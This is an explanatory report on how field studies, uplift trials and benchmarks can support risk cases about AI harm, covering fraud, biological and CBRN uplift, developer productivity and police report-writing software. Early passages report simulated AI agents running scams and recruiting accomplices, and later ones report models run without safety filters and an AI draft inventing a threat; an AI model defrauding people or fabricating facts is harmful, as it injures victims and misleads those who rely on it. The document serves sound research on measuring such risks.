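# Field studies and ethnography as evidence of harm from AI

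## What a risk case has to show

In field studies, researchers observe people where they ordinarily live and work. In ethnography, the longest kind of field study, a researcher spends months or years with a group to learn how its members do things and what those things mean to them. Most of what we know about a new AI system comes from other sources, such as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for the system, and controlled trials, in which volunteers attempt a set task with the system's help. People who assess the dangers of AI need field studies because neither of these methods shows whether criminals, employees or public bodies will use the system, or who will get hurt if they do.

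Before a company releases a new language model, a regulator may want to know whether it will increase fraud. Some existing benchmarks address this question. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tests whether models will run an advance-fee scam on an online marketplace, in which the victim pays up front for something that never arrives. Models play both sides of every conversation, and no people take part. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) simulated a social platform full of AI agents and found that models with more general capability tended to be better at fraud. It also found that success in conversation was a poor guide to the total damage. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 60.2 percent of its private conversations, about the same as another model in the test, but it had far more effect on the simulated population because it also promoted its scams in public and used accomplices.

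Real fraud has steps that the simulation lacks. For example, if a fraud ring doesn't have enough bank accounts to receive the money, better scripts won't help it much.

Crime statistics do not settle the regulator's question either. IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists investment fraud as the costliest type in 2025, at $8.6 billion. Reported losses of all types came to $20.877 billion, and according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a news report on the figures, AI-related complaints accounted for $893 million of that, or about 4 percent. SecureWorld calls this a floor, since victims often fail to report. That is a fair description of how much fraud involves AI, but a less fair one of how much fraud AI has added, because some of those victims would have lost their money to a fraudster without AI.

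### Terms and methods

A risk case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about how likely and how severe the harm from an AI system is. It developed from the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The paper follows an older standard in defining a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use. The developer usually writes the safety case, and the assessor may miss what the developer missed. After the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, Charles Haddon-Cave proposed in 2009 that engineers write risk cases instead, so that assessors would look for failures. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes using both documents. Outside experts would write a risk case against the AI system, and the regulator would hear both sides as a court does.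 The term "risk case" is also useful for any argument about the size of a risk, whatever its conclusion.

Every risk case needs a threat model, which is an account of who would cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. The term causes confusion because it has two meanings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that security engineers use it for threats to a computer system, whereas people who work on AI risk often use it for threats the system poses to others.

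Uplift is how much access to AI changes what people can do. The standard way to measure it is an uplift trial, which gives AI to one randomly chosen group, withholds it from another and compares how they do on a set task. The control group normally keeps ordinary internet access, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that this comparison is getting less clean. Search engines now have AI built in, and participants can use commercial chatbots at home. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) classes uplift trials as a kind of field test. For this report, it is better to keep them separate from field studies, because their participants are volunteers working on an assigned task.

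Five methods do go into the field, or at least collect what people leave behind there.

A field experiment takes place where people ordinarily live or work, on tasks that matter to them. The researcher decides who gets the tool, preferably at random, so that a difference between the groups can be attributed to the tool. When researchers cannot control access, they may be able to use a natural experiment instead, comparing groups whose access differs because of some event or rule, such as a ban that takes effect in one city but not in a neighboring one.

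In a diary study, participants record what they do or feel at intervals over days or weeks. This picks up slow changes, such as a growing reliance on a chatbot, that people misremember in interviews months later. Keeping a diary takes a lot of effort, and some participants drop out.

Deployment data are records of how people use an AI system after release, and the provider usually holds them. Ziosi and colleagues sort these data into three kinds: data on where organisations deploy models, data on how people use particular applications, and reports of incidents and impacts. The first two can cover very large numbers of users, but a chat log doesn't record what happens after the user closes the window.

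Offender research uses online forums, interviews, and police or court files to study the people who do the harm. It is the most direct evidence of their motives and which tools they use. Selection bias is a persistent problem because the offenders who boast online or get caught may not resemble the rest.

Ethnography is prolonged observation of a group in its own setting. An ethnographer in a benefits office might notice that caseworkers approve AI summaries without reading them, which isn't recorded in any log and which few caseworkers would volunteer to an interviewer. But one researcher can watch only one or two offices.

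The reader has to ask about the external validity of findings from all five methods, meaning how far they hold for other people, places, times or models. Each method is prone to different errors, so a careful author checks the same claim with several methods whose errors are unlikely to coincide, which is called triangulation.

### From intent to loss

A misuse case has to show that someone intends harm and adopts AI, which means using it regularly rather than just trying it or talking about it. It also has to show that AI raises that person's chance of success, that each success does some harm, and that some of that harm remains after banks, police and intended victims have responded.

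The later links can change a conclusion based on capability alone. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) concluded that using a model as an assistant to hackers was not a high-risk form of misuse at the time, even though the model tested complied with about 90 percent of requests and was accurate about half the time. The researchers reasoned that it offered attackers only modest gains in speed and learning, and sped up techniques they already had. They judged adoption by reasoning about what attackers would find worthwhile, without observing what any attackers chose.

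As arithmetic, the chain looks like this:

change in harm = N1 × [a × p1 + (1 − a) × p0] × H1 − N0 × p0 × H0

N is the number of attempts in a year, and a is the share of them that use AI. The chance of success is p0 without AI and p1 with it. H is the harm per success. N0 and H0 are the values before AI, and N1 and H1 are the values after. For a newly released model, "before" includes the older models, so the regulator in the fraud example should compare the new model with those.

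If AI changes neither the number of attempts nor the harm per success, the formula simplifies to N × H × a × (p1 − p0). The last factor is the uplift that a trial measures. Its effect on harm is proportional to adoption, so even a large uplift adds nothing if no offender uses the tool. A trial can also miss harm. If AI reduces the effort per attempt so much that offenders make ten times as many, with the same chance of success and the same harm per success, losses grow tenfold even though a trial correctly shows no uplift in success. Fraud by text message may well fit this pattern.

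Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) name these routes in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Efficacy uplift raises the chance of success, volume uplift raises the number of attacks, and target uplift lets attackers go after larger, richer or better-defended victims. Murray and colleagues also split N into the number of offenders and the number of attempts each one makes. Across their nine models of cyberattacks, no single factor drove the increase in risk. Those results rest on estimates by experts and by language models standing in for experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

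The formula makes two simplifications. First, it has no separate term for defenders. A bank that delays suspicious transfers lowers every fraudster's chance of success, whether or not they use AI, so the p0 inside the square brackets may need a lower value than the p0 in the baseline. Second, the formula assumes that offenders who adopt AI are otherwise like those who do not. If the most skilled offenders adopt it first, a success rate taken from average volunteers will be wrong for them.

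A laboratory test can mainly estimate the gap between p0 and p1, and only on a stand-in for the crime. The probability p is itself a product. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which also multiplies attempts by success by harm, breaks an attack into phases and multiplies the chance of passing each one, given success in all the earlier ones. A test that covers only some of the phases therefore leaves p unknown. For evidence of capability, the paper relies on a simulated corporate network that an AI agent must attack in 32 steps, and it notes that this does not directly measure how often criminals succeed.

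The rest has to come from outside the laboratory, and much of it currently has no empirical source. Anterola and colleagues describe their attack volumes and success probabilities as illustrative assumptions. Their best-documented quantity is the baseline, the total harm from cybercrime without AI. They adopt an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Reported losses are not a substitute for this estimate. The FBI's figure for 2024 was only $16.6 billion.

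Asking experts is of limited help. Murray and colleagues had nine cybersecurity specialists estimate the inputs for one attack scenario, discuss their differences and estimate again. Their answers varied much more on quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than on probabilities of success. Some of that difference is an artefact, because a probability cannot exceed 1 while a count of attackers has no upper limit. Still, expert opinion is least reliable on roughly the terms that laboratories cannot measure, which is a good reason to fund field research on them.

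### Harm without a malicious user

AI can cause a lot of harm without anyone intending it. For example, a hospital, school or welfare office introduces an AI tool, and its staff reorganise their work around it. The checks that used to catch mistakes weaken because people trust the output, have less time per case or fall out of practice. Then a mistake gets through, and somebody is denied a benefit or given the wrong drug.

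*Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025) reports that 69 percent of the real-world AI harms in an earlier study of incidents arose in the interaction between people and AI, while fewer than 10 percent of safety evaluations examined that interaction. Incident collections contain only what someone noticed and reported, so the 69 percent is not a rate for all harm, but the gap between these reported harms and what evaluators test is still large.

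Laboratory tests supply the error rate for this chain. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, use the example of an 11 percent "hallucination rate", the share of answers in which a model makes something up. They ask what the 11 percent is a percentage of, and for whom. The harm depends on whether users notice the false statement, correct it, or believe it and copy it into the next document. Two offices could use the same software with the same error rate and harm very different numbers of clients.

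An analyst also cannot simply multiply the links together, as with misuse, because they affect one another. Staff may trust a more accurate tool more and check it less, so its errors, though rarer, may go unnoticed more often. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes hazards, which are possibilities of future harm, from harms that have happened, and argues that reducing hazards one component at a time may not reduce the harm. Its example is Hurricane Katrina. The recovery effort concentrated on the broken levee and produced a flood-control system costing $14.5 billion, but the nearly 1,400 deaths also had to do with run-down public services and other decaying infrastructure.

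### Measuring what follows from use

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a plan for measurement. It calls a system's immediate output, which may be accurate, biased or toxic, a first-order effect. Second-order effects are the longer-term consequences of people using the system, such as changed habits or jobs, and third-order effects are broader shifts in society. In this scheme, benchmarks measure only first-order effects. To learn whether an AI assistant improves the quality of work, an evaluator needs methods closer to those governments use to judge social programmes.

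*Reality Check* mainly proposes field testing with hundreds or thousands of people. The same participants would return for several sessions over days or weeks, so that evaluators could see them adapt. Evaluators would assign conditions at random, keep participants or raters blind to them where possible, and combine the logs with surveys of what people did next. *Reality Check* is a position paper and reports no such test. It acknowledges that this work is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark, especially when it involves ethnography, and that feedback from thousands of people is not enough by itself to establish effects on democracy or the workforce.

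Schwartz and Waters extend this argument in a white paper introducing FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, which is based at Virginia State University. They compare today's evaluations to clinical trials, which test a compound under tight control. A city planner cannot use a trial result to predict how a virus will move through a particular school system. That requires epidemiology, the study of how disease spreads through populations, and Schwartz and Waters want an equivalent for AI. They describe three layers of evidence: benchmarks, which are like laboratory results; pilots, audits and incident reports, which are like a doctor's case reports; and long studies across many sites, which are like disease surveillance. Their example of the middle layer is a workplace study in which employees with AI tools took on a wider range of tasks and found their work more intense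 and more fragmented. A manager looking only at capability scores might have expected the tools to free up time.

The comparison with epidemiology is a good one, but AI research is less developed. Epidemiologists have death certificates, registries and agreed definitions of a case, whereas there is no agreed definition of a case of AI-enabled fraud, and the victim who files the complaint often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages. FRAME is also some way from a field study. Its participants are members of remote panels who work through realistic scenarios in what the white paper calls a testing sandbox, with proxy tasks in place of dangerous ones. *Reality Check* also places its field tests in a simulated environment. These settings protect participants and make results comparable, and they may well show how ordinary users handle a wrong answer, but they will not show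 what a fraud ring does with a new model or what a nurse does with one at the end of a night shift.

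## What uplift trials and benchmarks establish and where they stop

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Such a score shows what a model can answer, but not whether an untrained person could use the answers at a laboratory bench. The few published attempts to test this had been very small or very short.

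### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran a much larger trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, participants worked on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers supplied equipment and materials but no instructions. The AI models ran without their safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

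The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The widest gap was in keeping cells alive, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without. None of these differences was statistically significant across all participants.

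Most specialists had expected more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median forecast was 12 percent completion without AI and 27 percent with it. The 17 virologists among them were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 percent.

### How much nine completions can show

The precision of a comparison like this depends mostly on how many people succeed, and only nine did. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group. If one more person in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 0.99, and with two more it would have been 1.18. Two more successes by chance could therefore have made AI appear to help rather than hinder, a point that Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also makes.

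With 4 and 5 completions in the two groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly √(1/4 + 1/5), or 0.67, so the 95 percent interval extends by a factor of about 3.7 on either side of the estimate. Hong and colleagues used a more exact method and got an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Narrowing it to a factor of 1.5 on either side would take nearly 50 completions in each group, or roughly 1,500 participants in total at a success rate of 6 percent.

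The trial was this imprecise because the work was harder than Hong and colleagues had expected. They chose their sample size assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing.

So a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't establish that there was no effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter for safety, then test whether the data rule it out. It gives a fivefold gain as an example. For these models and these people, the Active Site interval excludes a fivefold gain but not a doubling.

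After the results were in, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks. More people completed each single task than completed the core sequence, so the model draws on more completions. The estimated gain on a "typical" task is 1.42-fold, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at all. The 1.42 is easy to misuse in a risk case because it describes one task. For the three core tasks together, the same model gives 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

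Completion is a crude measure when almost everyone fails, so Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22, and it succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner. These results are the trial's best evidence that AI helped, and they suggest that it did so by getting people started and moving them along. But the step counts are not independent evidence, because nobody reaches the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, and an early lead therefore shows up again at every later step. An analysis that treats the steps as a sequence put the probability of a benefit between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

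### Why the AI helped so little

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Within the AI group, heavy users of the models did no better at the cell task than light users, and 40 percent of the group never uploaded a photograph to a model. The AI group's belief that the AI was helping fell between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

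A later analysis of the same trial casts doubt on one explanation for its result, that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and which is hard to write down. If that explanation were right, better models would change little. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the one task on which the AI group had done slightly worse. The task includes a planning step that needs only a computer, and the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as passing it. According to the notebooks, only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and the transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice. Twelve of those 29, or 41 percent, then succeeded at the bench. That figure may overstate novices' manual skill, since people who plan well may also be more careful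 with their hands, but it is still much higher than the 12 out of 56, or 21 percent, that the original coding implied.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well show more uplift. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did this reanalysis with RAND. Other SecureBio scientists argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that inexperience is a weak safeguard in any case, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

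Current models still have trouble with whole plans, though. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests them on complete experimental designs, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly consisted of separate questions. GPT-6 Astra, the best system tested, passed 27 percent of the protocol-writing tasks. With ten attempts at each, it solved 36 of 50. The extra attempts help a novice less than an expert, because someone has to recognise which of the ten drafts is sound.

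### Fourfold gains on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, and 47 with scientific training and programming skills worked in only one condition. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, novices with AI beat experts without it, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

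This interval begins almost exactly where Active Site's interval for a typical task ends, but the two results are compatible. In a task done on a computer, the answer is the finished product, so a participant can pass on what the model wrote. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices who used them. At a lab bench, the participant has to carry out the advice, notice when it is wrong and try again.

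The baseline success rates also differ. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post about the study, reports accuracy of about 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it, so the AI group still got most answers wrong. A large ratio is possible only when the starting rate is low. In the Active Site trial, 55 percent of the internet group managed the cell task, so even perfect help could have multiplied that rate by at most about 1.8. Eight weeks of unlimited attempts may also have let people find through searching and trial and error what a chatbot would have told them on the first day. The fourfold figure can therefore support a risk case only for steps where people without AI usually fail because they lack an answer.

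Some evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points to larger effects closer to actual laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, and that novices in the institute's own studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first finding is about writing a plan, so it is closer to Zhang and colleagues' work than to Active Site's. The second is harder to reconcile with the Active Site result, but that novices can succeed is a weaker claim than that AI made the difference.

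AI also does not always produce much better plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an AI model before its release by having non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks on paper. One group had the model from the start and another never had it. A third wrote a plan without it, then revised the plan with its help on a second day. This design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one, which matters because a real offender may already have a plan. Experts graded the results without knowing which group had written them. The model's instructions sometimes earned expert-level ratings, but the plans improved enough to meet the researchers' preset standard only in the radiological domain.

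### Describing behaviour or testing for an effect

Some researchers doubt that these studies should test for an effect at all. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, reached this view after a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience each had two tries at a common biology task. Four of the five with ChatGPT finished it, as did three of the five with only the internet. That difference is too small to support a conclusion, especially since staff had helped participants who got stuck.

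The researchers learned more by watching the volunteers. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. With the later, text-based version, some people lost time searching through overly long answers. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that people and situations vary too much for a yes-or-no test to make sense. They want observers to record the kinds of mistakes people make at each stage, and to give those notes as much weight as the success rates. They also want tasks divided into segments that people can attempt even after failing the previous one. In the Active Site trial, people could not attempt some tasks without completing earlier ones, so the results on those later tasks partly reflect who had completed the earlier ones.

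Descriptive research does find causes. Researchers had to read notebooks and transcripts to discover how many Active Site participants had started from an unworkable plan. But a developer that has promised to add safeguards above a certain level of uplift needs to know how large the uplift is, and observing ten people closely cannot establish that.

Those who want a formal test disagree about which error it should guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they ask for trials large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, at the usual 5 percent significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines drawn from fields such as medicine, economics and psychology, and sets the level at 0.5 percent for new causal claims. The stricter level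 suits a company that wants to advertise a productivity gain, but when assessing risk it would make many real dangers look unproven unless the trials were much larger than any so far.

### Cost and timing

Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, drew five lessons from it in a post for METR. The trial cost $1.9 million, and he puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. He therefore thinks the scarce resource is skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation. The trial took the full attention of four such people for over a year.

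Timing is the harder problem, because a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti suggests running large trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that companies rely on in between. This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which rules out models that anyone can download. He also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because building them can take months.

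He also notes that the trial covered one threat model, a novice doing bench work, and that others will be harder to test. He warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

The guidelines recommend keeping the same model version throughout a trial. Active Site instead let participants use GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as soon as they came out, in the last weeks of the study. This kept the trial up to date but left some uncertainty about which models the result describes. The guidelines also cite interviews with 16 people who have run uplift trials and struggled with changing models and with control groups that keep getting more used to AI.

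Vaccaro and colleagues propose that, once enough trials exist, a regression could predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Human participants would then be needed only for spot checks and for models with high predicted uplift. The idea is sensible, but fitting the regression requires many trials, and those published so far differ in their tasks, participants and measures of success.

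### Novices and experts

Most of these trials measure what AI does for novices, and some critics think this is the wrong group to study. People with training ask better questions and are quicker to spot a wrong answer, so they are likely to benefit from a new model before novices do. If companies add safeguards only after novices succeed, trained people may already have been getting dangerous help for some time. Trained scientists were also behind some of the best-known past attacks. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can extend what experts can achieve by letting them test far more designs than before.

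The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose there are a thousand untrained people for every trained biologist, and that equal shares of both groups would attempt an attack. Trained people would then account for most of the successful attacks only if their chance of success was more than a thousand times higher. That may well be true of a very difficult attack, where an untrained person's chance is close to zero, but it can't be true of an easy one where novices succeed even one time in a hundred, because a chance a thousand times higher would exceed 100%. People therefore disagree partly because they have different attacks in mind, so the threat model in a risk case should specify the attack before anyone chooses whom to test.

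There is little evidence about people with more skill. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and they differ so much from one another that two small groups of them may not be comparable. A partial solution is to have each expert work both with and without AI. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used this kind of design to study researchers who reproduce published results. Five of them shared 20 papers, each assigned at least once to someone working by hand and at least once to someone working with an AI agent. In hacking, little was known about attackers below expert level, so the AI Security Institute commissioned the trial in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges.

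There still seems to be no published randomised trial of trained biologists doing laboratory work. The closest evidence is weak and comes from ordinary science. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### What a trial leaves out

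Trials are valuable because they assign access at random, which separates the effect of the tool from the skill and determination of the people who would choose to use it. No other method isolates the effect of access so well, and Righetti calls trials "first among equals" as a source of evidence on risk. Researchers still need to check that control groups follow the rules. In Active Site's trial, four of the 76 people in the internet control group admitted to occasionally using AI, though excluding them did not change the conclusions.

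A trial isolates one factor, the difference in the chance of success. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how much that factor matters to the final risk, which they defined as a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The forecasters had to use their own judgement about everything between the laboratory and the outbreak. After they saw the Active Site result, their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and nearly half of them did not change their estimates. When asked to imagine a later trial with a fivefold uplift, they only about doubled their estimate of the risk.

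The trials do not reproduce an offender's motive. Active Site paid its participants by the hour. Gupta and colleagues had theirs play an invented attacker with a life history and a path to radicalisation, but role-play cannot show how many such people exist or how long they would persist after a failure. Participants also could not choose their method. Gupta and colleagues assigned the weapon and the target, whereas a real offender can drop a difficult plan for a simple one, and AI might influence that decision either way. Active Site's participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial left out steps where an offender could fail or attract attention.

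Participants also worked alone, and the organisers blocked email and messaging. A real group can divide the work or recruit someone with training, and may then need AI less. Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory, and it is unclear what months of extra practice would do. With more time, the AI group might have turned its lead in the early steps into completed tasks, or the internet group might have caught up. People would probably also have got better at using the models, and Righetti gives this slow learning as a reason trials may understate the real effect.

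Fear of arrest probably means that offenders get less help from AI than the participants in these studies did. The participants didn't risk prison by typing a question. An offender has to consider that the provider may keep the conversation and pass it to the police, and some will ask vaguer questions or avoid the tool altogether. Safety filters may also hinder them, although 89.6 percent of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the filters.

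## Running field experiments in workplaces, schools and public services

Participants in a field experiment, unlike those in an uplift trial, do work they would have done anyway, and this can change the result. In 2024 Google gave 96 of its software engineers the same large programming task. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimates that AI features cut the time the task took by about 21 percent, though with a wide margin of error. When METR had programmers work on their own projects the next year, AI made them slower.

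Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the METR study in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 developers had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long every task would take with and without AI. The researchers then assigned the tasks at random, allowing AI for 136 and forbidding it for 110. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent.

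The choice of tasks probably explains some of the contrast between the two groups of engineers, but it may not explain all of it, because they used different tools. METR's programmers slowed down more on the tasks they knew best, and they reported that the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of their own projects. People lose that advantage when researchers set a task that is new to everyone.

### Choosing what to randomise

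METR randomised tasks rather than people, so each of its 16 programmers worked both with and without AI. Differences in skill between them therefore largely cancelled out, which allowed such a small study to detect an effect. But this design misses any effect that outlasts the task. If using AI gradually weakened a programmer's skills, they would also do worse on the tasks without AI, and comparing the two conditions would not reveal the loss. To study skill loss or dependence, researchers have to assign each person to one condition for weeks or months, as in a four-week trial of chatbot use.

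A field experiment sometimes has to randomize groups rather than individuals. Pupils in the same class share answers, and a caseworker with an AI tool may hand difficult cases to a colleague without one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomization according to how participants affect one another. A school trial may therefore have to randomize classrooms, and a welfare agency testing whether an AI tool wrongly denies people benefits may have to randomize whole offices.

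Larger units reduce precision, because results within a unit resemble one another. As a rough correction, researchers divide the number of observations by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of observations per unit and ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between units. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested software that drafts police reports. They randomised 85 officers, who wrote 755 reports. That is about nine reports per officer, and on a logarithmic scale about a tenth of the variation in writing time lay between officers. The divisor is then 1.8, so the 755 reports carry about as much information as 410 independent ones. For welfare offices with 200 cases each and the same ρ, the divisor would be about 21. Adding offices would help such an experiment much more than adding cases.

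### Defining the comparison

METR compared tasks on which AI was allowed with tasks on which it was not. The screen recordings show that programmers chose not to use AI on about 16 percent of the tasks where it was allowed. This comparison is useful to employers and AI companies deciding whether to grant access, since they can't dictate use. Comparing only the tasks on which people actually used AI with the rest would lose the benefit of randomising, because people choose to use AI on the tasks where they expect it to help.

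Researchers also have to decide what the control group does instead. In the police trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, the control officers wrote reports as usual. Adams and colleagues point out that many officers already use templates for common offences, so the software may have replaced a partly completed form. A department whose officers write everything from scratch might see a larger effect.

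For a risk case, the control condition should be the arrangement the AI tool would replace, including that arrangement's checks. If a hospital would otherwise have hired another pharmacist, comparing the tool with an understaffed pharmacy will make the tool look safer than it is.

### Felt speed and measured speed

METR's study is a good reason not to rely on users' own reports of whether a tool helps, even though they are the easiest evidence to collect. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, but it had added 19 percent. They were not poor judges of their work in general, since their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. Outside experts were even further off about the effect of AI, with economists predicting a 39 percent saving and machine-learning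 researchers 38 percent.

The recordings show that programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Some said this took less effort. A task that takes less effort may well feel shorter, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on how much this mattered.

More recent self-reported gains are much larger, but they are hard to interpret for the same reason. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked. The gap exists partly because people use AI for extra tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for data they could have read in a table. METR's own staff, who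 knew about the earlier study, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined the seven respondents with the most extreme claims. It could see public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Police officers were similarly positive about the report-writing software. Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Writing at the speed of hype*, surveyed officers after the Manchester trial and found that 48 percent of those with the software said it saved them time. Officers who had not been given it rated it about as highly, which suggests that many opinions did not come from using it. In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an episode of the podcast Just Science, Adams says the officers' belief is simply untrue. That goes a little too far, because the average effect could be zero even if some officers saved time and others lost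 it.

The trial also had problems measuring time. Axon, which makes the software, had publicised an officer's statement that it cut report-writing time by 82 percent. Adams and colleagues measured the minutes between an officer opening a report in the records system and submitting it, so time spent away answering a call counted as writing time. They had planned for a standard deviation of 47 minutes, but a few reports with very long recorded times pushed the actual figure to 519. Their main estimate is a saving of 30 minutes per report, with a 95 percent interval from about 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost.

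On a logarithmic scale, which gives the extreme reports less weight, the estimated time saving is 2 percent, with an interval from about 20 percent less time to 20 percent more. The trial therefore rules out anything near 82 percent. But it could easily have missed a saving of 10 percent, which would be useful to a busy department, even though Adams and colleagues call the trial well powered.

Police officials also say that checking takes up much of the time that drafting saves. Matthew Barter, a police lieutenant who worked on the trial, gave that explanation in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* and added that officers still had to enter a lot of data by hand. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the same software after three months. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, their deputy chief also blamed the time spent on review.

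### Choosing an outcome that is a harm

The danger of AI-written police reports is that a false statement in one helps to convict someone, and measuring the time saved reveals little about that danger. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, note that nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so the report is often the main account of what happened. They describe a test of Axon's software in Australia in which the draft said that a person with a hidden gun had threatened a woman's life. In the body-camera footage, the woman had said there were no threats. An officer caught the mistake, but this was a test on an old case.

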